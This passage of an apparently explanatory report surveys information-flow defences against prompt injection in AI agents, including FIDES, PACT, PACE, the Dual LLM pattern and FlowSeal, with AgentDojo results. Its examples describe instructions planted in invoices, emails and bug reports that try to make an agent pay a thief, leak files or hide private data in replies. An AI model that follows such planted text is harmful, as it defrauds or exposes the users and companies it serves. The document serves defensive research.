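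The guarantees also depend on correct labels and trustworthy tools. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are all trustworthy. If the company's mail connector labels an attachment's filename as trusted, an instruction in the filename will pass the trusted-action check. If the payment tool also emails a receipt to an address on the invoice, the application will check the payment but not the email. A model can also still misread a legitimate invoice.

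### Label creep

Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to pay the rent, a fixed sum to an account in the company's records. If the agent reads the post first, the application refuses the rent payment, even though the post had nothing to do with it. The post was in the model's input, so the application has to assume that it influenced the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem, and concludes that for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

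Labels also only become more restrictive. *APPA* (2026) proves this for its own system, in which each new item can reduce the number of permitted readers or lower the trust level, but never reverse either change. As a result, restrictions spread until ordinary work stops, which is called label creep. Kolluri and colleagues report that enforcing such policies has reduced agents' task completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

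Paying the rent in a separate session with a fresh context would avoid that false hold. More generally, a company can divide work among several agents so that only some of them see untrusted or secret data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents passing labelled data to each other to find out how much this helps.

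The simulation contained no language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls needed the results of others. The researchers divided the calls among the agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on labelled data, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured the loss of usefulness as

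loss = tool calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label / all tool calls

If a single agent makes 20 calls in sequence and the fifth is the first sensitive one, calls 5 to 20 all count, so the loss is 16/20, or 80%.

The main comparison simulated ten ways of connecting five agents, with ten million runs for each. The researchers compared each arrangement with an ideal one that had exactly the direct links the task needed. In a mesh, all agents can contact each other directly. In a star, all messages pass through a central agent, which picks up labels from some agents and spreads them to others. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the star's loss was about five percentage points higher than the ideal's, a hierarchy's about four and a ring's about three. The mesh matched the ideal.

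Groups lost less when more of their possible direct links were present (rank correlation −0.96). That correlation comes from only nine arrangements, because it leaves out the ideal one, which changes with each task. Adding agents also reduced the loss but created more connections to monitor. A mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents helped in every arrangement.

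Even the ideal arrangement had a substantial loss, since a call that needs sensitive data has to carry the sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't remove the problem and that agents also need a safe way to relax labels. The conclusion is convincing because it follows from the join rule and doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. The loss figures include both calls that a policy would allow, such as reading another file, and calls that a company would be right to block, so they are not false hold rates.

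A separate session can unblock the accounts agent's rent payment but not its payment to the supplier, because the invoice determines how much to pay the supplier.

### Finding out which inputs mattered

If the application could show that the post had no influence on the rent payment, it could leave the post's label off. Costa and colleagues describe a method for this from *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). It estimates which items in the context influenced the answer, removes the others and has the model generate a new answer from what is left. The new answer needs only the labels of the remaining items, and Costa and colleagues report that it is about as useful as the original.

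This is a cautious form of finer tracking, because the model that writes the final answer never receives the removed items. If the estimate is wrong, the answer may get worse, but it can't contain text copied from a removed item. A small implicit flow remains, because the choice of what to remove depends on the whole context.

Other methods keep the original answer and try to measure what influenced it, so a measurement error can remove a label that should have stayed. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to each passage would alter the model's output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the model is very confident. If an invoice makes the model almost certain to choose one payment, small changes to the invoice barely affect the probabilities, so the invoice appears to have had no influence.

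Removing a passage to see whether the answer changes can also mislead. If the thief's account number appears in both the covering email and the attachment, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, adding two extra copies of a passage cut this method's accuracy from 93–97 to 54–69, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Sightline, the researchers' own tool, uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model draws on earlier parts of a text. A model may attend to a passage without using it, so the researchers trained Sightline on labelled examples to tell the difference. They then set its threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of real influences. With that limit at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels on calls from open-source programs, depending on the model.

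The researchers also tested Sightline on 120 steps from AgentDojo runs in which an agent was under attack. It removed 50% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real influences on average. A rule against consequential calls with an untrusted label stopped all 34 calls made to carry out an attack.

This is probably the best evidence so far that finer tracking can reduce false holds without letting obvious attacks through, but zero out of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% at the 95% confidence level. The limit on misses is also an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, while attackers have good reason to write something different. Xu and colleagues also prove that a weak signal can't establish that a passage had no influence.

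### Checking the trail afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for influence after the agent has finished. It searches the log for outside text that reappears in an action, copied or reworded. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the outside text been replaced with something neutral. It also stores labels with the agent's saved memory, so it can connect a document read on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

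Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. It detected 187 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline based on FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory.

The comparison makes broad labelling look less safe than it is, because the baseline looked for known paths from a source to an action. The basic tracked loop instead labels everything the agent does after reading outside text. If the labels are right, the loop wouldn't miss an influence on a later action in the same session, but it would cause many more false holds. NeuroTaint's results are good enough to help an investigator find which email led to a payment. They are weaker grounds for allowing a payment, and NeuroTaint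 examines the log only after the payment has gone out.

### Tracking each argument

Another way to reduce false holds is to check which part of a call the outside text influenced. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule that gives the whole call one label either blocks the summary or lets the page choose who receives it.

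Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as "content" for the body of an email or "target" for a recipient or bank account. It also records where each value came from. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. Before a call runs, PACT checks each argument against the rule for its role. The company using the accounts agent could let the amount and reference number come from the invoice but require the account number to come from its own supplier records. A thief could still inflate the amount but could not redirect the payment.

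When the researchers gave PACT the correct source of every value, it completed all the legitimate tasks and blocked all the attacks in 17 scenarios designed around this distinction. In a full AgentDojo test, where PACT had to work out the sources itself, it blocked all 27 attacks with each of the three strongest models and completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks. The same models completed 46% to 60% without a defence, and 29% to 31% with CaMeL, a system that keeps outside text away from the planner. PACT's gain over CaMeL is useful, but the test is weak evidence of security because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without a defence.

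PACT's main weakness is identifying where a value came from. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77% of the time and the argument's role 87% of the time. If it mistakes the thief's account number for one from the company's records, the payment goes through. PACT also doesn't cover harmful text in an argument that may contain outside content, or attacks that make the agent choose a dangerous tool but fill in its arguments with trusted values.

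*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that many tasks depend on outside influence, so its presence isn't a sign of an attack. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result has to supply the file's identifier, but it has no authority to add a second recipient. The application should therefore check whether the user's request supports the action, as well as where the details came from.

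Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the two checks in *PACE*, which traces the source of each argument and compares the effects of each call with what the user's request authorises. They also test each check separately. These are some of the results with Qwen-3.8-27B as the agent's model. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
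|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Tracing sources only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparing effects with the request only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| The complete system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Tracing alone stopped the attacks mainly by preventing the agent from acting. Comparing effects with the request was nearly as secure and let the agent do far more work. The complete system can allow a call that the tracing check blocked if the request authorises it, which recovers most of the lost AgentDojo tasks. The table covers selected cases. On the full benchmarks, the complete system reduced task completion by at most three percentage points.

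PACE can also lose track of protected data if the agent paraphrases it, translates it or splits it into pieces, although it recognises data that the agent copies or puts into a standard encoding. Language models often make such changes, so the check against the user's request has to catch what the tracing misses. This check works well for "send the report to Alice", which names the recipient. But "Pay the invoices that came in this week" doesn't specify an amount or account, so the application needs to get them from another trusted source, such as the company's supplier records or a purchase order.

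## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

In the basic tracked loop, the first invoice the agent reads makes its whole context untrusted, and the application then refuses every payment. The agent can avoid this if its planner, the part that chooses the next tool call, never reads the invoice. Something else then has to read it, and the planner has to handle the invoice's text without seeing it.

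### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If the clerk asks for a summary of a supplier's latest email, it works like this:

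1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model replies "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2", and the controller inserts the summary before the clerk sees it.

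Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any time. If an email makes that model ask for a payment, the result is a strange summary, because the model has no payment tool. But the controller must never show the summary to the privileged model, since it could contain the same attack reworded. The controller can pass on an answer from the quarantined model only if it can check that answer against a fixed list, such as a list of categories.

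Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Six design patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, described six ways of building agents that resist injection, including Willison's. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of models can be reliably safe, so all six limit what an agent can do. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

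| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text in an invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into preset tool calls and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent can't use the invoice either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
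| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the application combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text by name only, and a quarantined model reads it | Falsify the quarantined model's answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values that the program passes along |
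| Context minimisation | The application removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it, such as the user's own request | Much the same as before, because the pattern mainly guards against attacks in the user's request |

In one example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a single malicious file could make it send other files to a thief. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. The malicious file can at most be counted as an invoice, which the thief could also achieve by sending a fake one.

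Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the planning and Dual LLM patterns to limit an email assistant only slightly, because text from outsiders should rarely determine which actions it takes. This seems optimistic for an accounts agent, which has to respond differently to an invoice, a payment reminder and a complaint.

### How FIDES uses variables

FIDES, the system developed by Costa and colleagues, combines the Dual LLM pattern with security labels. (CaMeL is a related design that, as *The LLMbda Calculus* describes it, refines the pattern with code generation.) Willison's controller hides everything that comes from outside. FIDES hides a piece of data only if adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive. For the accounts agent, it works as follows:

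1. The mail tool returns three emails, with a label on each field. The time of receipt is trusted, but the subject and body are not.
2. The application leaves the time of receipt visible. It stores each subject and body in a new variable, along with its label, and gives the planner a name such as "#read_emails_0.body#" instead.
3. The planner's context is still trusted, because nothing untrusted has entered it.
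4. The planner can use the name as an argument in another tool call. The application replaces the name with the stored text just before it checks and runs the call.
5. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question about a variable. The application stores the answer in another variable, which is untrusted too.
6. If the planner can't continue without seeing the text, it can open the variable. The text then enters the context and taints it, so the application will refuse many later calls.

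With variables, the planner can make a trusted call with an untrusted argument. A policy can therefore treat an email's recipient and body differently, as PACT does. The basic loop can't make that distinction once the agent has read the invoice.

### Three requests for the invoice mailbox

Costa and colleagues illustrate the limits of this method with three tasks, adapted here to the accounts mailbox. The entries show whether the planner's context stays trusted.

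| Request | Ordinary agent | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the last three emails to the manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise the last three emails and send the summary to the manager | No | No | Yes |
| If one of the last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar | No | No | No, unless the company accepts a yes-or-no answer as safe |

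To forward the emails, the planner calls the mail tool and then passes the variables to the sending tool. It does this without reading the emails, so an instruction planted in them never reaches it.

A model must read the emails to summarize them. If the application used only variables, the planner would have to read the emails itself, and the application would then treat its request to send the summary as untrusted. A quarantined model can read them instead. The planner asks for a summary, receives it as a new variable and sends that variable to the manager without reading the emails.

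The planner has to decide whether to create a calendar event for the meeting. The quarantined model can find the answer, but the planner can't use it while it stays in a variable. If the planner reads the variable, an outsider's text has influenced the choice of action.

Costa and colleagues propose limiting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no before the planner opens it. If the answer is yes, the planner asks that model for the date, time and participants, and passes them to the calendar tool in another variable. A yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack, although it still breaks a strict rule against untrusted influence.

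The first two requests are data-independent, which has an exact definition. Let *D* be the set of possible mailboxes, and let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete task *t* with mailbox *d*, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*.

At least one sequence of actions works whatever the emails contain, provided that the actions can refer to variables by name. No such sequence exists for the meeting request task, because the agent should create a calendar event only if the mailbox contains a meeting request.

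Tasks that depend on untrusted content are hard because the outsider who wrote it is supposed to influence what the agent does. For example, when a customer emails to ask for a meeting, the agent should create a calendar event. The agent can't do this if the email is hidden from the planning model, but letting the model read the email gives an attacker the same influence as the customer.

A company can sometimes arrange its work so that the plan doesn't depend on what the messages say. "Pay the invoices that came in this week" requires something to recognise the invoices when they arrive among other mail. If suppliers send them to a separate address that receives nothing else, the planner can follow the same steps for every message. Each payment still needs an amount and an account number, but these can stay in variables that the planner doesn't read.

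### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. These span four suites: a workspace (with email, calendar and files), a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The researchers paired each user task with every injection task in the same suite. They assumed that the attacker who planted the instructions knew which tools the agent had.

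With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Hiding untrusted text in variables prevented most of the attacks, but FIDES could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policy checks on, no injections succeeded against either planner.

Two choices in the test make the zero easier to reach. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A developer has to label fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluded attacks that the policy allowed or that changed only the wording of an answer, so the zero counts only attacks that broke the policy. In one excluded attack, the agent added an event with no participants to the user's calendar. In another,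 it told the user to visit a place because it was "incredibly gorgeous".

The cost appears in how many tasks the agents completed when no attack was present:

| Model | Planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
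| GPT-4o | FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | Basic | Off | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | Basic | On | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1 | FIDES | Off | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| o1 | FIDES | On | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

With checks on, FIDES outperformed the basic planner in every category except travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks did little to hurt the basic planner's performance there. The basic planner also didn't have to handle variables.

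On average across the four suites, the unprotected basic planner completed about 84% of tasks with either model, while FIDES with checks completed 50% with GPT-4o and 61% with o1. With GPT-4o, using variables lowered the completion rate by 24 percentage points even without the checks, often because the model confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. Adding the checks lowered it by another 11 points. With o1, the variables lowered the rate by only six points and the checks by 17.

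The second loss is mostly false holds, since the tasks were harmless and the user wanted them done. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file taints the context, and the application then refuses to schedule the payment. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended, which is accurate for the policy, but the user still has an unpaid bill.

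They also sorted the tasks by hand according to whether the planner needs to see untrusted content. It does in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in only 10% of travel tasks and 5% of workspace tasks. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of banking tasks, almost exactly the share in which the planner doesn't need to see untrusted content. A better model would therefore help much more in the workspace and travel suites than in banking.

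The match in banking is partly luck, because FIDES completed some tasks by guessing. One task asked it to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without opening the transaction's description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, but the same guess could change a customer's password over an ordinary large payment.

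### Results with newer models

Newer models replaced GPT-4o and o1 long ago. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, repeated the AgentDojo tests in 2026 with models up to GPT-5. They also counted the tasks that an agent could complete if a person approved every harmless call that failed a check.

| Model | Basic planner with checks, no approvals | FIDES with checks, no approvals | FIDES with checks and unlimited approvals |
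|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 78.9% |

The gap between the last two columns is a fairly direct measure of false holds. It grows from six percentage points with GPT-4o to 22 with GPT-5. GPT-5 is much better at the tasks, but the policy still stops it when it opens untrusted text and then tries to act.

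Many of these holds were avoidable. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and rules, opens fewer variables unnecessarily. With GPT-5, it completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals.

Hiding untrusted text from the planning model can help an agent complete more tasks under attack. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a test in which agents comment on or upvote posts on imitation websites containing planted instructions. On the imitation Reddit site, with o4-mini as the model, a basic agent completed 36.1% of tasks and PRUDENTIA completed 63.9%, because the planted text did not distract it. These tasks never depend on what a post contains, so they suit this design unusually well.

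The variables and extra model calls also cost money. For GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimate that the average cost of a task rose from 0.4–1.1 cents to 1.5–3.3 cents, depending on the suite. For an agent that pays invoices, this increase is trivial compared with the cost of one wrongly held payment.

*SPA*, from August 2026, isolates the planner further. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, never receives the tools' results and can't revise the plan. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the system completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without flow checks and 29.0% with them. Attacks succeeded in four of 949 runs without the checks and in none with them.

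The checks in SPA hurt performance more than those in FIDES did, probably in part because they also apply to a call's arguments. If an invoice supplies the amount, a rule that requires trusted arguments blocks the payment even though the invoice did not influence the plan. The policies that Costa and colleagues tested did not check the source of a payment's arguments, so the payment could go through. Results for FIDES with the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, but a better model would still leave a choice between blocking genuine invoices and trusting their contents.

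### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft released a version of FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the feature with an agent that reads public bug reports. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of passwords and post it in a public comment. By default, the planner never sees the report. If the developer lets the planner see it, the planner may follow the instruction and read the file, but the application then blocks the comment because the context contains private data.

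Developers have to label what each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or identifying a user. They can label a whole tool or individual items in its results. They also have to set rules for tools that act, which can forbid use in an untrusted context and limit how confidential the data that the tool handles may be. For the accounts agent, they might label all incoming mail untrusted and private, and forbid use of the payment tool in untrusted contexts.

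Microsoft's documentation gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Untrusted tool results | The application hides them in variables |
| Policy checks | On |
| A call that fails a check | The application blocks it and returns an error |
| Results from a tool with no label | Untrusted and public |
| Quarantined model | None; the application returns placeholder answers until the developer supplies one |
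| Log of calls that were blocked or sent for approval | On |

The announcement and the documentation give different defaults for tools that the developer forgot to label. According to the announcement, the application treats them as trusted and public. If so, an unlabelled mail tool would put strangers' text straight into the planner's context. The documentation's default is safer because it treats these tools as untrusted, but it still assumes their data is public, so an unlabelled payroll tool could leak salaries. Developers should set the default themselves and check it.

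When a call fails a check, the developer can have the application ask a person to approve the call instead of blocking it. The person sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the failure. Microsoft admits that these requests are coarse, because they don't show everything that led to the label.

Developers can also turn enforcement off while the application keeps tracking labels, to see what would have been blocked. This is a good way to measure false holds before they affect anyone, but the checks don't protect the agent during the trial, so it's safer to use copies of old emails and disable payment.

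The announcement says a protected tool will not run if any of its inputs come from an untrusted source, but Microsoft's documentation describes the same setting as a check on the context. If a trusted planner passes a hidden account number to the payment tool, the first rule would block the payment and the second would allow it. A developer should test which rule applies, using a made-up invoice, before connecting a real bank account.

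The first release is also limited to Python, and its quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, without a follow-up. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, but the rules there cover only selected GitHub tools.

### False content that breaks no rule

Isolation stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions, but it doesn't make the text true. Suppose a supplier's email warns that an invoice is overdue, and another email contains a hidden instruction to say that nothing needs attention. The quarantined model may follow that instruction and write a reassuring summary. The planner then sends the summary to the manager, as the user asked, and no check fails. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty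 summary.

In this example, the harm spread from one email to another because the same model call read both. The map-reduce pattern limits this by giving each email its own call. The malicious email can then falsify only its own summary, although the system still has to combine the summaries without letting one influence the others.

Replies are riskier than summaries because they leave the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model may have access to private information when it drafts a reply. A planted instruction can make the model hide that information in the draft, for example in invisible characters. If the user asked the agent to reply to the attacker's email, the attacker is the intended recipient. The permitted-flow rule alone would block the reply, but the policy tested with FIDES also allows it if the decision to send it was trusted.

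A false bank account number is even harder to defend against, because it needs no planted instruction. A thief sends an invoice in a real supplier's name but with the thief's own account number. The planner requests the account number from the quarantined model, which copies it correctly. *SPA* gives a similar example, in which the agent follows the right plan but pays an account the attacker chose.

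In the AgentDojo tests of FIDES, the rule for payments checked whether the decision to call the payment tool was trusted, but not where the account number came from, so this fake invoice would have passed. Requiring the account number to come from the company's own supplier records, as in the PACT example, would stop it.

Even that protection can fail if a person changes the records. Suppose the agent shows the clerk a summary that includes the line "The supplier has moved to a new bank and asks you to update its details". The clerk types the new account number into the supplier records, which the application treats as trusted. The next payment goes to the thief because the number lost its untrusted label when the clerk copied it by hand.

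In 2023, Willison warned about a related trick in which a planted instruction makes the assistant persuade the user to copy encoded private data into an attacker's website, so the user does what the agent has no permission to do. Costa and colleagues note that the application still has the untrusted label when it displays such text, so it could show a warning beside it. The warning would help if it led the clerk to call the supplier, on a number that didn't come from the email, before changing the account number.

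## Release by rule, through narrow formats and automatic checks

The accounts agent can't pay a supplier without using information from the supplier's invoice. The strict rules for tracking and isolation block that information from influencing the payment, so the company needs exceptions. It can write them in advance as rules that the application applies without asking anyone.

### Endorsement and declassification

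Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. Declassification relabels confidential data so that more people may read it. The accounts agent may need to endorse the amount on an invoice before paying it, and to declassify the payment date before telling it to the supplier.

Neither operation changes the data, so an endorsed amount can still be wrong. An endorsement should also apply only to its stated use, so an amount endorsed for one payment shouldn't become the supplier's new credit limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a policy has to authorise each exception and that the application must keep checking the actions that follow.

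An exception is of little use if an attacker can trigger it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who tampers with untrusted data learn no more than one who only watches. In practice, untrusted text must not affect whether a release happens or what it contains.

Costa and colleagues point out that their trusted-action rule, used alone, provides a form of robust declassification. The rule lets the clerk send a confidential file to an auditor only if the agent has read nothing untrusted. Otherwise the application couldn't determine whether the clerk or an outsider had caused the release.

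### Narrow answers in FIDES

FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, as in the meeting request example, or to a choice from a fixed list. The application enforces the format while the model writes, so a planted instruction can change which answer the model gives but can't make it write anything outside the allowed answers.

FIDES also records the type of answer in its label. The types range from yes or no, which can carry the least information, through a choice from a list, to free text, which can carry the most. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential action but block untrusted free text from doing so.

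A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

| Answer | Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion | About 33 |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The labels don't track the total number of bits released. Under the join rule, data derived from ten yes-or-no answers still has the type "yes or no", although an attacker who controls all ten can choose among 1,024 outcomes. With 34 such questions, a planner could reconstruct any ten-digit account number that the policy bars it from reading directly. A sound rule has to count all the answers that one outsider can influence, including those from earlier sessions and other emails.

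However, even a one-bit answer can do a lot of harm. If the planner asks "Is this invoice due for payment?" and pays when the answer is yes, a thief only has to make the answer yes. Limiting the number of bits limits how many outcomes the thief can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is.

A better test is whether the company could accept every possible answer, even if a thief chose it. Sorting an email into one of eight folders probably passes, but paying whatever account the invoice names does not. The company could make the yes-or-no answer safer by allowing payment only to the account in its supplier records, against an open purchase order and up to the amount ordered. A false "yes" could then pay a real supplier too early, but couldn't send money to a stranger.

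The source of the options matters too. A choice between two account numbers carries only one bit, but if one of the numbers came from the thief's email, that bit is enough to redirect the payment.

Costa and colleagues left narrow answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. No attacks succeeded in those tests, but this result is not evidence that narrow answers are safe.

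### The endorse rule in the LLMbda calculus

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and a program can make untrusted data trusted only with the explicit command `endorse`. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines how the command changes a label.

Write a label as (*i*, *s*), where *i* is the level of trust and *s* the level of secrecy. If a program endorses a value labelled (*i*, *s*) to trust level *t*, the result has the label

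*pc* ⊔ (*t*, *s*)

where *pc* is the label of whatever led the program to this step. The rule has two important effects:

- The secrecy level *s* carries over, so endorsing a secret password produces a trusted password that is still secret. Garby and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that endorsement can't become a way to leak secrets. The proof allows one exception, which is that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes.
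- If untrusted data led to the endorsement, *pc* is untrusted and the join makes the result untrusted again. The command runs but has no effect.

The second effect is the trust counterpart of robust declassification. Suppose that, before anyone reads the invoice, the planner writes a program that extracts the amount, endorses it and pays it to the account on record. The endorsement works because only the clerk's request led to it.

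Suppose the program instead endorses the amount only if the invoice contains a statement that the finance director has approved it. Because this condition depends on the invoice, *pc* is untrusted, so the amount stays untrusted and a payment tool that requires a trusted amount rejects the call. Without this part of the rule, a thief could get the amount endorsed by writing that statement in the invoice.

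The rule also makes the order of steps important. If a program checks that an invoice's category is on an approved list and then endorses it, the endorsement has no effect, because the check reads the untrusted category. Garby and colleagues instead endorse a temporary copy first. The program uses the copy if it is on the list, and otherwise returns the original, still untrusted. The list has to be fixed in advance, or the limit of log₂ *n* bits no longer holds.

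A chain of endorsements can still defeat the rule. If a program endorses an invoice's free-text payment instructions and a model then writes code from them, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value, refusing to endorse anything that already has the mark, and keeping the plain `endorse` command out of code that models write. They haven't yet stated precisely what this guarantees.

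To test the language, they built an agent in it and ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. The agent completed more tasks when it could endorse data. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% with endorsement and 62.5% without. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 65% and 54%.

Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. However, in 873 of those runs the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so two of 423 is a fairer figure. Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The agent faced this combination in three runs with GPT-5.2, and the attack succeeded in two of them.

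That task is very similar to paying an invoice. Garby and colleagues argue that an account number can't come from a short list, and that the only reason to trust the one in the file is that the user asked the agent to follow the file. This is too pessimistic for a company with supplier records. A company with 200 regular suppliers, for example, already has a short, fixed list of their account numbers. The application can narrow the list to one by looking up the supplier named on the purchase order.

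### FlowSeal and the one-word verdict

A fixed list doesn't help with text the agent writes itself, such as a reply to a supplier. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to check such text for confidential information. Their system, FlowSeal, protects the records a personal assistant can read. In one test scenario, Emily wants her ex-husband Mark's medical diagnosis from Jane's agent. She shares a page of notes and invites the agent to fill in Jane's section, without asking for the diagnosis.

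FlowSeal handles the agent's attempt to write on the page as follows:

1. The application keeps a list of protected records, with the owner and permitted readers of each.
2. A program outside the agent's model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to known bad ones.
3. For any other recipient, the program gives a separate model the relevant protected records and the proposed text, without the conversation that led to them.
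4. The model answers SAFE or BLOCKED. It gives no explanation, because an explanation could itself reveal something.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised outsider unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. This exception is large because the proof shows only that an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the check, not that the verdict is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using models as checkers because nobody can state precisely what they will allow, let alone prove it.

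A SAFE verdict is supposed to mean that the text contains nothing from the protected records. The researchers call this declassification, but it is a useful way to correct label creep, where a label has spread too far. Actual secrets are released only with the owner's consent.

The shared-page attack extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items from an agent protected only by a carefully written prompt, and 0.5% from one with FlowSeal. Across all eight kinds of attack, the agent with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

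The researchers also replaced the checking model with a fixed answer. When the answer was always SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of harmless tasks, but the shared-page attack extracted 24.9% of the items. When it was always BLOCKED, the agent completed no harmless tasks. The checking model's false blocks therefore probably reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks by about seven percentage points. A common mistake was blocking text that named a protected record without revealing its contents. The model also missed some paraphrases.

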